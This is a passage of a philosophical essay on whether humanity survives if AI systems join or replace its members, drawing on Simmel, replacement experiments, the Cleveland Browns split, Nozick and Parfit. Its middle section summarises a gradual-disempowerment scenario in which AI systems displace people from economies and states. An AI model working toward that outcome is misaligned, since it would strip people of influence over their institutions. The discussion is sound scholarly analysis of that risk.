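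*AI Declaration* supports this with an argument about speech. When a human committee member tells an applicant that she has won a grant, this changes the facts, because she becomes entitled to the money. The paper argues that if the university lets an AI system send the same message with the same effect, the system has made a declaration too.

The proposal may still count too many things as members. Some speed cameras are part of systems that issue fines automatically, so they help to create a legal duty to pay, but nobody thinks that a camera is a member of the police. A defender could reply that the law imposes the fine and the camera only detects the speeding, but then Miller could say that the university awards the grant and the AI system only applies its criteria. The proposal seems unable to distinguish the AI system from the camera without requiring some of the abilities it was supposed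 to do without, such as weighing one reason against another.

A committee's regulations could also settle the matter directly, by allowing AI members or ruling them out. Humanity has no regulations, so an AI system can't become a member by taking a seat. It would have to be a participant in some fuller sense. The best sign of this would be that people and the AI system could make claims on each other, such as holding each other to promises. Most people's dealings with AI systems are not like this yet. We correct a chatbot that makes a mistake, but few of us think we owe it an apology when we make one.

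Whether AI members could have such claims also affects what humanity could do. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* starts from the idea that only agents with some grasp of moral matters can be guilty of anything, which is why we don't morally condemn a dog that dirties the carpet. A company such as Boeing can have this grasp through its human members, but we can't assume that AI members would provide it. Another abstract published with *AI Declaration* concludes that a mixed group can have obligations only if members capable of morality fill enough of the relevant roles. *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, however, tentatively argues that AI systems, like corporations, could qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions.

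In Case 1, then, humanity could keep its obligations even if its AI members had no moral understanding, as long as human members still had enough influence over what it did. In Case 3, whether humanity could keep its obligations would depend on the AI systems alone. If those systems lacked moral understanding, they could preserve every record of humanity's promises and crimes, but nobody would be left who could keep the promises or be sorry for the crimes.

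## Whether slow replacement preserves a group

AI systems might replace humanity's members within a year or over several centuries, and many people would find it easier to believe that humanity had survived the slower change. Speed doesn't matter in most accounts of groups. Under accounts based on Effingham's sets, Wilhelm's sums, Fine's rules or shared norms, a group can pass from a to e to m to q in one afternoon. Anyone who thinks speed matters needs a separate reason, and Georg Simmel offered one in 1898.

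### Simmel's reason

Simmel's *The Persistence of Social Groups* starts from the view that only individuals exist. On this view, a group's unity at any one time consists in its members' effects on one another, which he calls reciprocity. We treat a state or a church as a thing in its own right only because these effects are too complex to trace one by one. This makes it puzzling how a group can last. The members of a committee influence one another while they serve together, but a member who retired years ago may have influenced a current member who can't influence them in return.

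Something has to connect members who live at different times. A shared territory helps, but if a conqueror drives out a country's population, the people who move in are a different civic group on the same land. Blood relationship matters much more to Simmel, largely because human generations overlap. Humans have no mating season, so children are born all the time, and old people are always dying. No generation begins at a particular moment, and nearly everyone alive at one moment is still alive at the next.

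The letters for the travel-grant committee come from Simmel's diagram, in which m to q replace a to e one at a time. Each stage keeps four of the five members from the previous stage. The first and last stages have no members in common, but he thinks we may still speak of one group. He thinks we could hardly do so if all five had changed at once. His idea of reciprocity suggests why. When m joins, m and the four remaining members influence one another, but after a sudden replacement the old and new members do not.

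He applies the same reasoning to laws, customs and political institutions. A group can lose all its original ones and still be the same group, provided it never changed them all at once.

Simmel also distrusted the word "gradual". He calls it a seductive self-deception to think, as people often do, that dividing a great change into tiny steps explains it. He considers the turnover of a group one of the few cases in which gradualness does explain something, but it explains only how we come to regard the group as the same, not how its members came to be entirely different.

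It is therefore unclear whether he thinks that slow replacement makes a group last or only makes it seem to. If groups are just a convenient way of describing individuals, there may be no fact about whether the committee is still the same one beyond how we regard it. But philosophers who think that groups are real things, such as Ritchie and Fine, have to ask whether the slowness affects the group itself or only how we regard it.

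Simmel's discussion of the Catholic clergy suggests that slow replacement does preserve a group. Priests can't rely on having sons to succeed them, so the Church always keeps enough priests in office to initiate new ones. Older members leave only after spending enough time with their successors to pass on the group's spirit and habits. Simmel thinks this is also why bureaucracies are so hard to change.

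This condition is stronger than overlap. Suppose the university replaces one committee member a day during a week in August, when the committee never meets. Each day's list keeps four of the previous day's five names, as in the diagram, but m to q arrive in September having learned nothing from a to e. Frick's human generations, who each start from nothing, also fail this condition, even though each descends from the one before.

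### Growth without departures

In Simmel's diagram, one member leaves whenever another joins, but humanity could also gain AI members without losing anyone. Suppose it starts with eight billion humans, none of whom ever dies or leaves, and grows by 5 percent a year by admitting AI systems. After a year it has 8.4 billion members, about 95 percent of whom are the original humans. In every later year, the previous year's members also make up about 95 percent of the new total.

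After n years, the founders' share is 1/1.05ⁿ, which is 50.5 percent after 14 years and 48.1 percent after 15. By year 15, then, most of humanity's members are AI systems, as in Case 1. After a century, the founders are less than 1 percent of members.

If humanity instead grows by 150 percent a year, it has 20 billion members after one year, and 12 billion of them, or 60 percent, are newcomers.

| | Growth of 5 percent a year | Growth of 150 percent a year |
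|---|---|---|
| **Members after one year** | 8.4 billion | 20 billion |
| **Founders' share after one year** | 95 percent | 40 percent |
| **AI members outnumber founders** | During the 15th year | During the first year |
| **Share who joined in the past ten years, after ten years' growth** | 39 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

Nobody has left in either case. If a group survives as long as most of its earlier members still belong to it, humanity survives both kinds of growth. But Simmel requires the earlier members to greatly outnumber those entering. Slow growth meets this condition every year, while fast growth fails it in the first year. His diagram doesn't show the difference between the two conditions, because four of the five old members stay and four of the five present members are old ones.

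Whether growth passes also depends on how often we count. Growth of 150 percent a year is about 8 percent a month, so if we counted every month, members from the previous count would make up about 93 percent of the total each time. If we counted only every 15 years, growth of 5 percent a year would fail. Any change that takes some time will pass if we count often enough, even the replacement of the whole committee in an afternoon, if the university replaced one member every hour.

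Given the condition about teaching, the speed of replacement can be measured against how long a newcomer takes to learn the group's ways. Under the faster growth, almost all members are beginners at any given time if learning takes ten years, but only about 7 percent are if it takes a month. AI systems may well learn quickly, since a language model has already absorbed a great deal of human custom before it joins a group. A fast change with good teaching could therefore preserve more of the group than a slow one without it.

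Even with the slower growth, human beings would not remain the main teachers for long. In the sixteenth year, about 830 million AI systems would join a membership that was already more than half AI. A newcomer could learn how to be a member of humanity entirely from others who had joined a few years earlier.

It is also unclear how to count the newcomers. Engineers can run many copies of the same AI system at once, so the 400 million who join in the first year might all be copies of one system. If those copies count as one member, the group gains only one member that year. If each copy counts separately, a single company could make the founders a minority by running enough copies.

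### Small steps can lead anywhere

Simmel's warning suggests an objection to the whole approach. If one small step never ends a group, no number of small steps can, because identity is transitive. A village choir of thirty singers could replace one singer with an accountant each month, and also drop a song and take on a client's tax return. After thirty months there would be an accountancy firm with no singers and no songs. The choir no longer seems to exist at that point, though it is hard to say in which month it ended.

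A company might survive a change as great as this. Nokia began in 1865 as a wood pulp mill in Finland and later became the world's largest maker of mobile phones, and people generally regard it as one company throughout. So if two groups change equally slowly and equally far, one may survive while the other doesn't, because they are different kinds of group. Singing is essential to a choir in a way that making pulp never was to Nokia.

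Someone who thinks the choir has ended doesn't have to identify the month. There is no day on which a child becomes an adult, but adults aren't children. Similarly, we can deny that the firm is the choir and accept that for some months there was no definite answer to whether the choir still existed. If slow replacement by AI would eventually end humanity, there might likewise be decades with no definite answer to whether humanity still existed. This is uncomfortable because people usually expect such questions to have definite answers, but it is no stranger than the slow end of an empire or a language.

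Overlap also isn't enough to make a group persist. Suppose b, c, d and e also sit on the library committee, with r in the fifth seat. The two committees share four of their five members, as neighboring stages in Simmel's diagram do, but nobody would say that one had turned into the other. To know which overlapping stages belong to the same committee, we need to know about appointments, rules or norms, and these might connect the stages even without overlap.

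Some groups seem to survive sudden replacement. In May 1949 a plane carrying the Torino football team crashed into the hill of Superga, near Turin, killing 18 players, nearly the whole first team. Torino fielded its youth players in the remaining matches of the season and won the Italian championship. Nobody thought that a new club had won it. Simmel could point out that the club had trained the youth players and still had its supporters and some of its officials. That is true, but it means the club's continuity depended on people outside the team it lost.

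How much slow replacement would help humanity survive depends on what humanity is. If it is a biological lineage, slowness makes no difference, because an AI system that joins in the hundredth year is no more a human descendant than one that arrives overnight. If it depends on norms, slowness gives people time to change their norms and chances to refuse further replacement. But those chances might not last. If the group grew by 5 percent a year by admitting AI members, and every member could vote on further admissions, the AI members could outvote the human founders from the fifteenth year on.

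### Replacing members in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested what slow replacement preserves by building small groups and replacing their members one at a time. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reviews this work, including an influential 1961 experiment by Jacobs and Campbell. The experiment used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move by a few centimeters. Participants heard greatly exaggerated estimates of the movement from people secretly working for the experimenters, then gave their own estimates aloud and went along with the exaggeration. The experimenters then replaced the members one by one with new participants, until everyone who had planted the exaggeration was gone.

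The exaggeration remained detectable for about four or five more replacements, or "generations", after the people who introduced it had left the group. The estimates then returned to those of ordinary groups. Baum, Richerson and colleagues describe the decline as gradual in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*.

A practice can vanish even if nobody ever rejects it. If each generation takes on 95 percent of the previous generation's exaggeration, about 60 percent is left after ten generations and 8 percent after fifty. Jacobs and Campbell's groups lost their exaggeration much faster, partly because each newcomer could see the light and had some reason to doubt the others.

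Lynne Zucker repeated the experiment in 1977 with instructions emphasizing that participants belonged to an organization. According to Mesoudi and Whiten, this made newcomers significantly more faithful to the planted norm. People seem to preserve an arbitrary custom better when they see it as part of an institution, which fits the view that norms and recognition hold groups together.

Practices can last longer when they are profitable. In an experiment by Baum and colleagues, groups of four chose together whether to solve word puzzles on red or blue cards. A red puzzle earned each member 10 cents. A blue one earned 25 cents, but the group then had to wait one, two or three minutes. Since a puzzle took about a minute, red earned each member about 10 cents a minute, while blue earned about 12.5, 8.3 or 6.3 cents, depending on the wait. Every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving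 member, for 10 to 15 generations.

With the three-minute wait, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation, when one founder was left. With the two-minute wait, most groups preferred red, though two of them later shifted toward blue. With the one-minute wait, preferences fluctuated. Members explained the choice to newcomers, sometimes with false stories about how the payments worked. The results can't show that teaching alone maintained the preference, because newcomers could also notice which cards paid better.

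Caldwell and Smith (2012), in *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties*, removed most of this difficulty by studying signs that had no advantage over other possible signs. One member of each group of four drew pictures in black ink to convey colors such as pink or grey, and the other three guessed. After each round the most experienced member left and a newcomer joined, so by the fifth round none of the original four remained. The drawings became simpler and more arbitrary, until experienced members of one group couldn't understand another group's signs. Newcomers adopted their own group's signs without instruction, by watching the others draw and guess.

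Members of these groups overlap, as Simmel requires. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, a review of such methods, contrasts these groups with chains, in which each person receives something from the previous one and the generations never work together. People in a chain can influence only those who come after them, whereas members of a replacement group can influence each other even if they arrived at different times.

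Norms can also develop when generations don't overlap. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants passed short texts about imaginary creatures along chains of four generations. One text said that purple berries were poisonous to creatures called Glerks. The original texts in the first study only described dangers like this one, but new norms could emerge as people passed them on. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an economic experiment in which successive pairs of players tried to agree on one of two options. Pairs who received advice from their predecessors settled into stable conventions, but pairs who saw only a record of earlier choices didn't. This suggests that being taught by predecessors matters more than overlapping with them, and that a record of their choices is a poor substitute for advice.

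Even good teaching may not be enough to preserve a custom. *Norm reinforcement not conformity or environmental factors* (2024) reports a modeling study in which arbitrary traditions lasted mainly because people rewarded compliance or punished deviation, while copying the majority was less effective. If this is right, customs depend on older members who care enough to correct newcomers, as well as on newcomers who watch them.

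All of these studies measure whether a practice lasts, not whether a group does. When Jacobs and Campbell's participants went back to ordinary estimates, their group had lost a custom, but nobody would say the group had ended. The experimenters decided who belonged to each group, and every group broke up when the session was over. The studies are good evidence that slow replacement can pass customs on to people who never met those who began them. They are evidence about the survival of a group only if the group depends on those customs.

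### Conventions among language models

If AI systems replaced human beings slowly, it would matter whether they could take part in conventions as Caldwell and Smith's newcomers did. In the naming game, a standard test of how conventions begin, pairs of players each choose a name for something and succeed if they choose the same one. No player sees the whole population, and nobody is in charge. *Time Without Death* (Liu 2026) confirms in a simulation that populations of language models settle on a shared name in this game. Such populations also develop collective biases toward some names.

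Liu cites an earlier experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), which also found that a committed minority of models could impose a new convention on the rest. This counts against Simmel's reliance on majorities. A group could keep 95 percent of its members from year to year and still lose its conventions if the newcomers were stubborn and everyone else was accommodating.

The naming game shows that language models can form conventions, but not that their conventions survive turnover, because the same players stay throughout. An experiment closer to the human studies would replace the models one by one with others that had never seen the convention, and count how many replacements the convention survived. It would also have to account for how much language models already know about human games. When Liu had a language model play a cooperation game with a known last round, it tended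 to betray its partner near the end. When Liu removed the game's name and the usual labels for the moves, the betrayals stopped. The test had only three repetitions, but it suggests that the model was following a script it recognized. A model that adopted a human group's customs might also be following a script it already knew.

### A society whose members don't die

Liu argues that human society is a response to death. People die and take their skills with them, and newcomers arrive knowing nothing, so each generation has to pass on what it has. Kinship, inheritance, teaching and tradition are ways of doing this. AI systems don't face the same problem, because engineers can copy a system, restore an earlier version, or build a new one on what the old one had learned. Liu concludes that machine populations can coordinate as human ones do but lack the part of society that connects generations.

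Liu tested this in a simulation where simple learning programs had to match a hidden string of zeros and ones. In one population, when a program died, its successor received a copy of its skill. In another, the skill was lost, and only what the program had put into a shared record survived. Programs in both populations became about equally good, matching a little over 90 percent of the string. Liu then gave each population's shared record to complete beginners. Those with the record from the population that lost skills at death matched about 93 percent, while those with the record from the copying population matched 50 percent, no better than chance.

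The result is less striking than it sounds, because Liu set up the simulation so that the copying programs never added to the record. When Liu made record-keeping a trait that carried a penalty and could spread or die out by selection, mortality gave it only a weak and unreliable advantage. Liu accepts that death makes records necessary for skills to last but doesn't by itself lead anyone to keep them. Developers can copy today's AI agents, but these agents still write code, notes and shared files.

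In a second simulation, about promises, programs played a game in which one player had to trust another with an investment. Investors put in about 95 percent of what they could when moves were final, but only about 5 percent when players could undo them. Liu infers that a system that somebody can reset can't bind itself to anything. But players in the game could undo their own moves, whereas the power to reset a real AI system usually lies with the company that runs it. Resetting a system also doesn't undo what it has already done to others, such as paying an applicant a grant.

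Even if Liu is right about what machine societies lack, this may not bear on whether humanity would survive. Suppose that medicine ended aging and people stopped having children. Inheritance would lose most of its purpose, schools would close, and society might become unrecognizable, but the people in it would still be humanity. Mortality seems to shape human society without being a condition of belonging to it.

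By Simmel's measure, a humanity whose members never died would be as persistent as a group could be, since no letter in the diagram would ever change. In Case 1, however, human members would go on dying and being born, while AI members might stay for centuries. The AI members, though they joined last, would eventually be the oldest and the only ones who remembered the early years. Human children would learn many of humanity's customs from them.

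## Which one survives when members and institutions separate

In Case 2, AI systems fill the places in the states, companies and culture that human beings built, and human beings live on outside them. Both the people and the institutions come from today's humanity, so each has some claim to be humanity. Philosophers use the term "fission" for cases like this, where one thing splits into two that each have a claim to be the original.

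### How people could end up outside

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this might happen without any AI system seizing power. They think economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because these institutions needed them to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed around 60 percent for over a century. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human oversight lose out to those that don't, and people lose the wages they used to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Citizens might want the state to protect their jobs, but the companies replacing them can use their growing wealth to influence the state.

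People might stay comfortable, living on benefits while the economy turns to purposes they don't understand. Or they might lose the competition for land and energy, which could lead to their extinction, and so to Case 3. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The scenarios explain only how people could lose their places, while Case 2 also supposes that the AI systems in those places would be members.

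Kulveit and colleagues call the result "the permanent disempowerment of humanity". The institutions in their scenario are at least as powerful as before, so by "humanity" they must mean the people. This is some evidence of how we use the word, though they were worried about human welfare and weren't asking what kind of group humanity is.

### Why both can't be humanity

Jansen's point that two distinct groups can't both be the same earlier group applies here directly:

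1. After the separation, humanity is the group of human beings living outside.
2. After the separation, humanity is the group of AI systems running the institutions.
3. So the group of human beings is the group of AI systems.
4. But one has only human members and the other has none.
5. So lines 1 and 2 can't both be true.

Line 3 follows because identity is symmetric and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) derives both features from Leibniz's Law, the principle that if x is y, then whatever is true of x is true of y. Line 4 applies the same principle, because a single group can't both have and lack human members.

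We could avoid choosing between the two groups by saying that humanity includes both, as one library can have two branches. But then the people are still part of humanity, which is Case 1. Library branches also share a director or a catalog, whereas by this stage the people and the AI-run institutions might have almost nothing to do with each other.

The encyclopedia distinguishes symmetrical fission, in which both claimants have the same kind of claim, from asymmetrical fission, in which their claims rest on different relations. Fission is symmetrical when an amoeba divides. Czechoslovakia came close to this in 1993, when the Czech Republic and Slovakia each joined the United Nations as a new member and neither took over the old seat. Case 2 is asymmetrical because the people have the ancestry and the AI systems have the institutions.

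### The Cleveland Browns

In November 1995 Art Modell, who owned the Cleveland Browns, announced that he was moving the team to Baltimore. The city of Cleveland sued to keep it. In February 1996, just before the trial, the city and the National Football League (NFL) agreed on a settlement, and the Deseret News reported its terms:

- Modell could move his organization to Baltimore.
- Cleveland kept the name "Browns", along with the team's colors and heritage.
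- Cleveland would have another NFL team by 1999, either a new one or one from another city.
- The league would contribute up to $48 million toward a new stadium and pay the city's legal costs.
- Modell would pay the city $9.3 million in damages.

Case Western Reserve University's Encyclopedia of Cleveland History confirms that the city received the name, colors and records. Most of the players went to Baltimore, where the team became the Ravens. Cleveland had no team for three seasons. In 1999 the Browns returned with new players, except for two who had been on the 1995 roster.

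The NFL's official history treats the current Cleveland Browns as the same team that played there through 1995. The league's *Cleveland Browns* lists seasons from 1946 to 1995 and from 1999 onward, and the team's leading receiver is still Ozzie Newsome, who by 1999 was an executive in Baltimore. The Maryland State Archives' *Maryland at a Glance* likewise describes the Ravens as a newly formed team. The case is a puzzle because, according to the same NFL page, "the original team and staff relocated to Baltimore".

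There are at least five possible answers, and each can be tried on Cleveland and on Case 2:

| | The Browns | Humanity in Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **The members win** | The Ravens are the old Browns | The human beings outside are humanity |
| **The structure wins** | The team that returned in 1999 is the old Browns | The AI-run order is humanity |
| **The closest continuer wins** | Whichever team is closer to the old Browns | Whichever group is closer to today's humanity |
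| **Neither survives** | The old Browns ended in 1996 | Humanity has ended, though people are still alive |
| **It depends on context** | The Ravens for some purposes, the new Browns for others | The people for some purposes, the AI-run order for others |

### The members win

Gordon Hylton, a law professor, defends the first answer for the Browns in *How Art Modell's Greed Changed the Concept of Sports Franchises* (Marquette University Law School, 2012). On paper, Modell returned his old franchise to the league and received a new one, with the right to all his old players and staff. Hylton calls this exchange "pure fiction". The Dodgers kept their history when they left Brooklyn for Los Angeles in 1958. When baseball's Washington Senators moved to Minnesota in 1961 and a new team called the Senators started in Washington the same year, nobody thought the new team was the old one.

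These precedents show that a team can move and that a name alone doesn't make it the same team. They don't show that a team always goes where its players go, because in the earlier moves the players and the history stayed together. A reader named Gregory Young replied to Hylton that a franchise is its history, and that the Ravens never took the field as the Browns.

The first answer also works for only a limited time. The kicker Matt Stover, the last Ravens player who had played for the old Browns, left after the 2008 season. If the Ravens were the old Browns only because they had the same players, they stopped being the old Browns then. Hylton surely doesn't think so, but he then has to say what connected the later players to the earlier ones. The obvious candidates are the team's organization and the gradual overlap of its members.

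The same is true of humanity. A century after the separation, nobody outside the institutions would remember living inside them, and no original member would be left on either side. The people outside would still have a good claim to be humanity, based on descent. If humanity is a lineage, descent is enough. The Ravens can't base their claim on descent, because football players aren't the children of earlier players.

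### The structure wins

It is hard to say where the Browns' structure went. The relations among Modell, his staff and his players moved to Baltimore almost intact, although Modell changed the head coach. The relations to outsiders, including the fans, the city and rival teams, stayed in Cleveland, but from 1996 to 1998 there were no players to take part in them. If every place in a structure needs an occupant, as Ritchie's original account requires, the Browns didn't exist in 1997. Someone who agrees with Costigan that a group can exist without members could say that they existed all along, because the league and the city kept them going.

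Case 2 is simpler in this respect because the AI systems take over the places one after another, with no gap, and the people who leave don't take the structure with them. The scenario gives them no parliaments or companies elsewhere. If humanity were an organized group whose places didn't have to be filled by humans, the AI systems would have a much better claim to be humanity than the 1999 players had to be the Browns.

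Their claim might weaken with time, though. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, the institutions change once people are no longer needed. In an extreme version, nearly all economic activity goes into building computers and running calculations for purposes that have nothing to do with people. That economy would keep the positions that exist in ours but little of their original purpose. And if the structure of humanity includes families and friendships as well as parliaments and banks, much of it stayed with the people.

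### The closest continuer wins

Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) offers a general rule for such disputes. A later thing is the same as an earlier one if it is the earlier one's closest continuer. A continuer must have grown out of the earlier thing, so an unconnected lookalike doesn't count. The closest continuer must also be close enough, and if two continuers tie for closest, neither is the original.

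Nozick's example is the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria. He imagines that it had twenty members, three of whom reach Istanbul and keep meeting. In 1943 they hear that the others are all dead, and announce that they are now the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine others reached the United States and have been meeting there all along. The three accept that they were wrong and are only an offshoot.

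The example works because the American group is much like the one in Istanbul, only larger. The Ravens and the new Browns continue the old Browns in different ways, so we need to know how much each kind of continuity counts. Nozick says his view doesn't settle this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we score continuity of people and continuity of institutions from 0 to 1. In Case 2 the people outside score 1 for people and 0.2 for institutions, because they keep their families and languages. The AI-run order scores 0 for people and 0.9 for institutions. If continuity of people has weight w and continuity of institutions has the rest, the totals are:

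- People outside: w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.8w
- AI-run order: 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.9w

The people are closer when w is more than about 0.41, so changing the weight from 40 to 42 percent changes which one counts as humanity, from the AI-run order to the people. Nothing in Nozick's theory favors one weight over the other, so applying it to Case 2 mostly restates the dispute.

Cleveland's three years without a team raise another problem. In 1997 Cleveland had the Browns' name, colors and records and the promise of a new team, but only Baltimore had a team playing. The Ravens were then plausibly the closest continuer of the old Browns. By the fall of 1999 Cleveland had a team too, and fans could reasonably think it was closer. But the Ravens can't have been the old Browns in 1997 and stopped being them in 1999 without anything changing in Baltimore. Nozick could avoid this by comparing the two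 teams' whole histories, but then nobody could have known in 1997 whether the Ravens were the Browns.

The theory also makes a group's identity depend on its rivals. The settlement needed the approval of Cleveland's city council, so a vote in Cleveland could have decided whether the players in Baltimore were still the Browns. This isn't so odd for a football team, because leagues and cities help decide what teams there are, but it is much odder for humanity. If the AI-run order were humanity's closest continuer and a solar storm then destroyed it, the people outside would become the closest continuer. A disaster that some of them never heard about would either make them humanity overnight or mean that they had been humanity all along.

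### Neither survives

Another view is that the old Browns ended in 1996 and had two successors. This is roughly how the United Nations treated Czechoslovakia, and it respects the identity argument without choosing between the claimants. It is less convincing when the claims are so different. If the league had permanently retired the Browns' name and records, most people would have said that the team had moved to Baltimore, as the Dodgers had moved to Los Angeles. If a plane crash had killed all the players and the league had let Cleveland recruit new ones, most people would have said that the Browns had survived, as they did about Torino. Either the members or the institutions could have carried on the team alone, so it is strange to say that the Browns ended because both continued.

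This answer is even less plausible for humanity. In Case 2 there might be billions of human beings, with children and grandparents, yet the answer implies that humanity has ended because AI systems are so good at running its old institutions. It also implies that humanity would have survived if the AI systems had been worse at running them and the institutions had collapsed.

### It depends on context

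The Deseret News began its report, "Baltimore gets the team. Cleveland gets to keep the tradition." That may be a complete answer. The philosopher Peter Geach held that "x is the same as y" is incomplete until we say "the same what?" On his view, the Ravens could be the same squad as the old Browns without being the same franchise. If he is right, the identity argument fails because no single relation of identity connects its steps.

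Most philosophers would rather keep one relation of identity and say that the name "the Browns" was ambiguous. Until 1996 people could use it for a squad, a franchise and a tradition without trouble, because all three were in Cleveland. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a club that changes its rules, members and location, so that it's unclear whether the later club is the original one. This might be unclear only because the names are. An argument by Gareth Evans and Nathan Salmon supports this view. If it were indefinite whether the Ravens are the old Browns, the Ravens would lack a feature the old Browns have, that of being definitely identical to the old Browns. By Leibniz's Law they would then be two different things, so the question would have a definite answer after all. Critics question several steps, including whether "not definitely the same" implies "definitely not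 the same".

August Faller argued in 2019 that actual splits like this one favor a particular theory of how groups last. There are three main options:

- **Endurance theory.** A group has no temporal parts, so the whole of it is present whenever it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* contrasts this with the view that ordinary things persist by having such parts.
- **Worm theory.** A group is a long series of stages, and today's members make up only its present part.
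- **Stage theory.** A group is a single stage. To say that it will exist next year is to say that some later stage is related to it in the right way.

Despite its name, Wilhelm's "stage theory" is closer to the second option, because he identifies a group with the whole series. His later theory of counterparts is closer to Faller's.

Faller's argument rests on two premises: groups really divide, and it is implausible that two groups were in the same place before a split. The first matters because philosophers who study personal identity sometimes set fission aside as science fiction, since people don't really divide. The Browns' 1964 NFL championship illustrates the second. On worm theory, the series that leads to the Ravens and the series that leads to the new Browns both include the 1964 team, so two teams won the championship. Some endurance theories also imply that there were two teams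 from the beginning. On stage theory, there was one team in 1964, and two later stages are related to it in different ways. Which relation matters depends on the topic. Someone asking where the 1995 players went is asking about one relation, and someone asking which team holds Jim Brown's rushing record is asking about another. Stage theory doesn't conflict with the identity argument, because these relations aren't identity.

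This fits how people talk about the Browns very well. In Case 2, it could make it true that humanity will live on outside the institutions, if the topic is who will be born and who will suffer, and also true that humanity will still be governing cities, if the topic is what becomes of our governments.

The second premise is easier to resist than it looks. The chess club and the nature club can have the same members without being one club, so two groups can be in the same place. Faller could answer that those clubs differ in what they do, whereas nothing in 1964 distinguished the two teams. A worm theorist has a better reply, which compares the teams to Interstates 80 and 90. These share one roadway across northern Indiana and part of Ohio before they separate west of Cleveland. There is nothing mysterious about two roads sharing a stretch, and the two teams shared their early years in the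 same way. The remaining problem is how to count the teams. The NFL had 14 teams in 1964, and a worm theorist has to say either that there were really more, or that teams with the same stage at the time count as one.

An endurance theorist can also say that there was one team in 1964, not two, and that the split leaves us arguing only about whether it moved to Baltimore, stayed in Cleveland or ended. Huls, in *Dissertation Summary*, defends endurance theory against Faller, and also defends presentism, the view that only present things exist. He raises a dilemma for theories that give groups temporal parts. Their defenders usually say that any things make up a whole, so that they don't have to draw an arbitrary line between things that do and things that don't. But then you and all the ancient Egyptians belong to one group, and if they deny this, they have to draw the line after all. Wilhelm,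 who accepts a group made of a trout and a turkey, wouldn't be troubled by a group that includes you and the Egyptians. Others could say that you and the Egyptians make up a whole but not a social group.

A more serious worry is that stage theory, like Wilhelm's theory of counterparts, implies that nothing that exists now will literally exist later. Huls stresses that we blame governments for what they did years ago and expect them to meet old obligations, which seems to require that they still be the same governments. A stage theorist can say that today's government inherits the blame through the right relation to the earlier stage. But somebody in particular has to owe a debt, whatever the topic of conversation. The Cleveland settlement handled this by assigning each item separately, so that Modell owed the damages and the city held the records.

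Case 2 would raise many such questions, including who owns the oceans' minerals that now belong to "mankind as a whole", who has to clean up the nuclear waste, and who may speak for the dead. It might be fair to answer each one differently. But both sides of the Browns dispute accepted the league's authority, and humanity has no equivalent. The problem would be worse in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, because the people outside would have lost their influence over the courts that decided.

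The people in Case 2 would be in a stronger position on the question of who humanity is. The Ravens needed the league's permission to use the old name, and nobody belonged to the Browns by birth, as people belong to humanity. The human lineage would pass to the people in Case 2 whatever the courts decided. The AI-run order could at most have a claim to the shared enterprise, and the people would have some claim to that too, since they could still sing and teach their children to read.

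## Whether the survival of the group is what matters

In Case 2, the people outside could be certain that they were humanity and still be poor, powerless and unable to take anyone to court. In Case 3, suppose instead that someone proved humanity would persist with only AI members, and explained the proof to a couple whose grandchildren would be the last human beings. The couple would probably still ask whether the grandchildren would die young, why nobody would be born after them, and whether the AI systems could feel anything, and the proof wouldn't help answer these questions.

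### Parfit on persons and nations

The philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *The Unimportance of Identity* that even a person's own identity may matter less than people think. He imagines pressing a button on Earth. A machine then records the exact state of all his cells and destroys his body. A second machine, on Mars, uses the recording to build a perfect copy, who seems to remember pressing the button. Some people think Parfit would have traveled to Mars, while others think he would have died and left a replica.

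Parfit then supposes that an operation replaces only some of his cells with exact duplicates. If it replaces none, he survives. Suppose that if it replaces all of them, he doesn't. At 30, 50 or 70 percent it is hard to know what to say, and hard to believe that replacing a few more cells could decide whether he survives. If people had indivisible souls, there might be a hidden answer, but Parfit sees no good evidence for souls. He concludes that the question of whether he survives can be empty, which means that we could know everything that happened without answering it. Similarly, if we already know that several trees grow together on a hill, learning that they form a copse teaches us only about the word "copse".

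This suggests that identity can be indefinite, but not that it is unimportant. Parfit argues that it is unimportant using cases of division, which he discusses again in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*. Suppose a surgeon puts each half of someone's brain into a new body, and both people who wake up have the original person's memories and character. They can't both be the original, for the same reason that two groups can't both be humanity. But each is related to the original just as a sole survivor would have been, and it would be strange if having two such successors were as bad as having none. So what matters in survival is apparently the continuity of memory, intention and character, which normally accompanies identity but isn't the same thing.

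Parfit expects people to accept such claims more readily about nations than about themselves. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he says that a nation's survival just involves certain continuities, such as those of a people and a political system. The Norman Conquest of 1066 weakened these continuities in England, so it may be unclear whether the nation survived. He thinks that once we know how far each continuity weakened, there is nothing left to find out. Parfit (1982) lists demographic, territorial, cultural and political continuities. In Case 3, demographic continuity would end, and the others might hold to any degree. If Parfit is right, someone who knew how far each continuity held would know everything about Case 3, and the remaining dispute would be about whether to use the word "humanity".

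Parfit's claim about what matters in survival is harder to transfer to groups. A person about to enter the teletransporter wants to know whether she will wake up on Mars, and psychological continuity is a plausible substitute for the identity she was worried about. Only a group's members can worry about its survival, and they care about different things, such as their language, their land or their descendants. Parfit's argument gives us a reason to stop asking which future group would be humanity, but it doesn't settle which continuities we should care about instead.

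One of his examples shows how a person can survive the loss of what he cares about. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates and means to give them to the peasants. He fears losing his ideals, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her. When he does ask her years later, she may feel that agreeing would betray the young man she married. Nobody doubts that the husband has survived in the ordinary sense. Similarly, humanity might last a million years and abandon everything that people now hope it will stand for.

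### Humanity as valuable for its own sake

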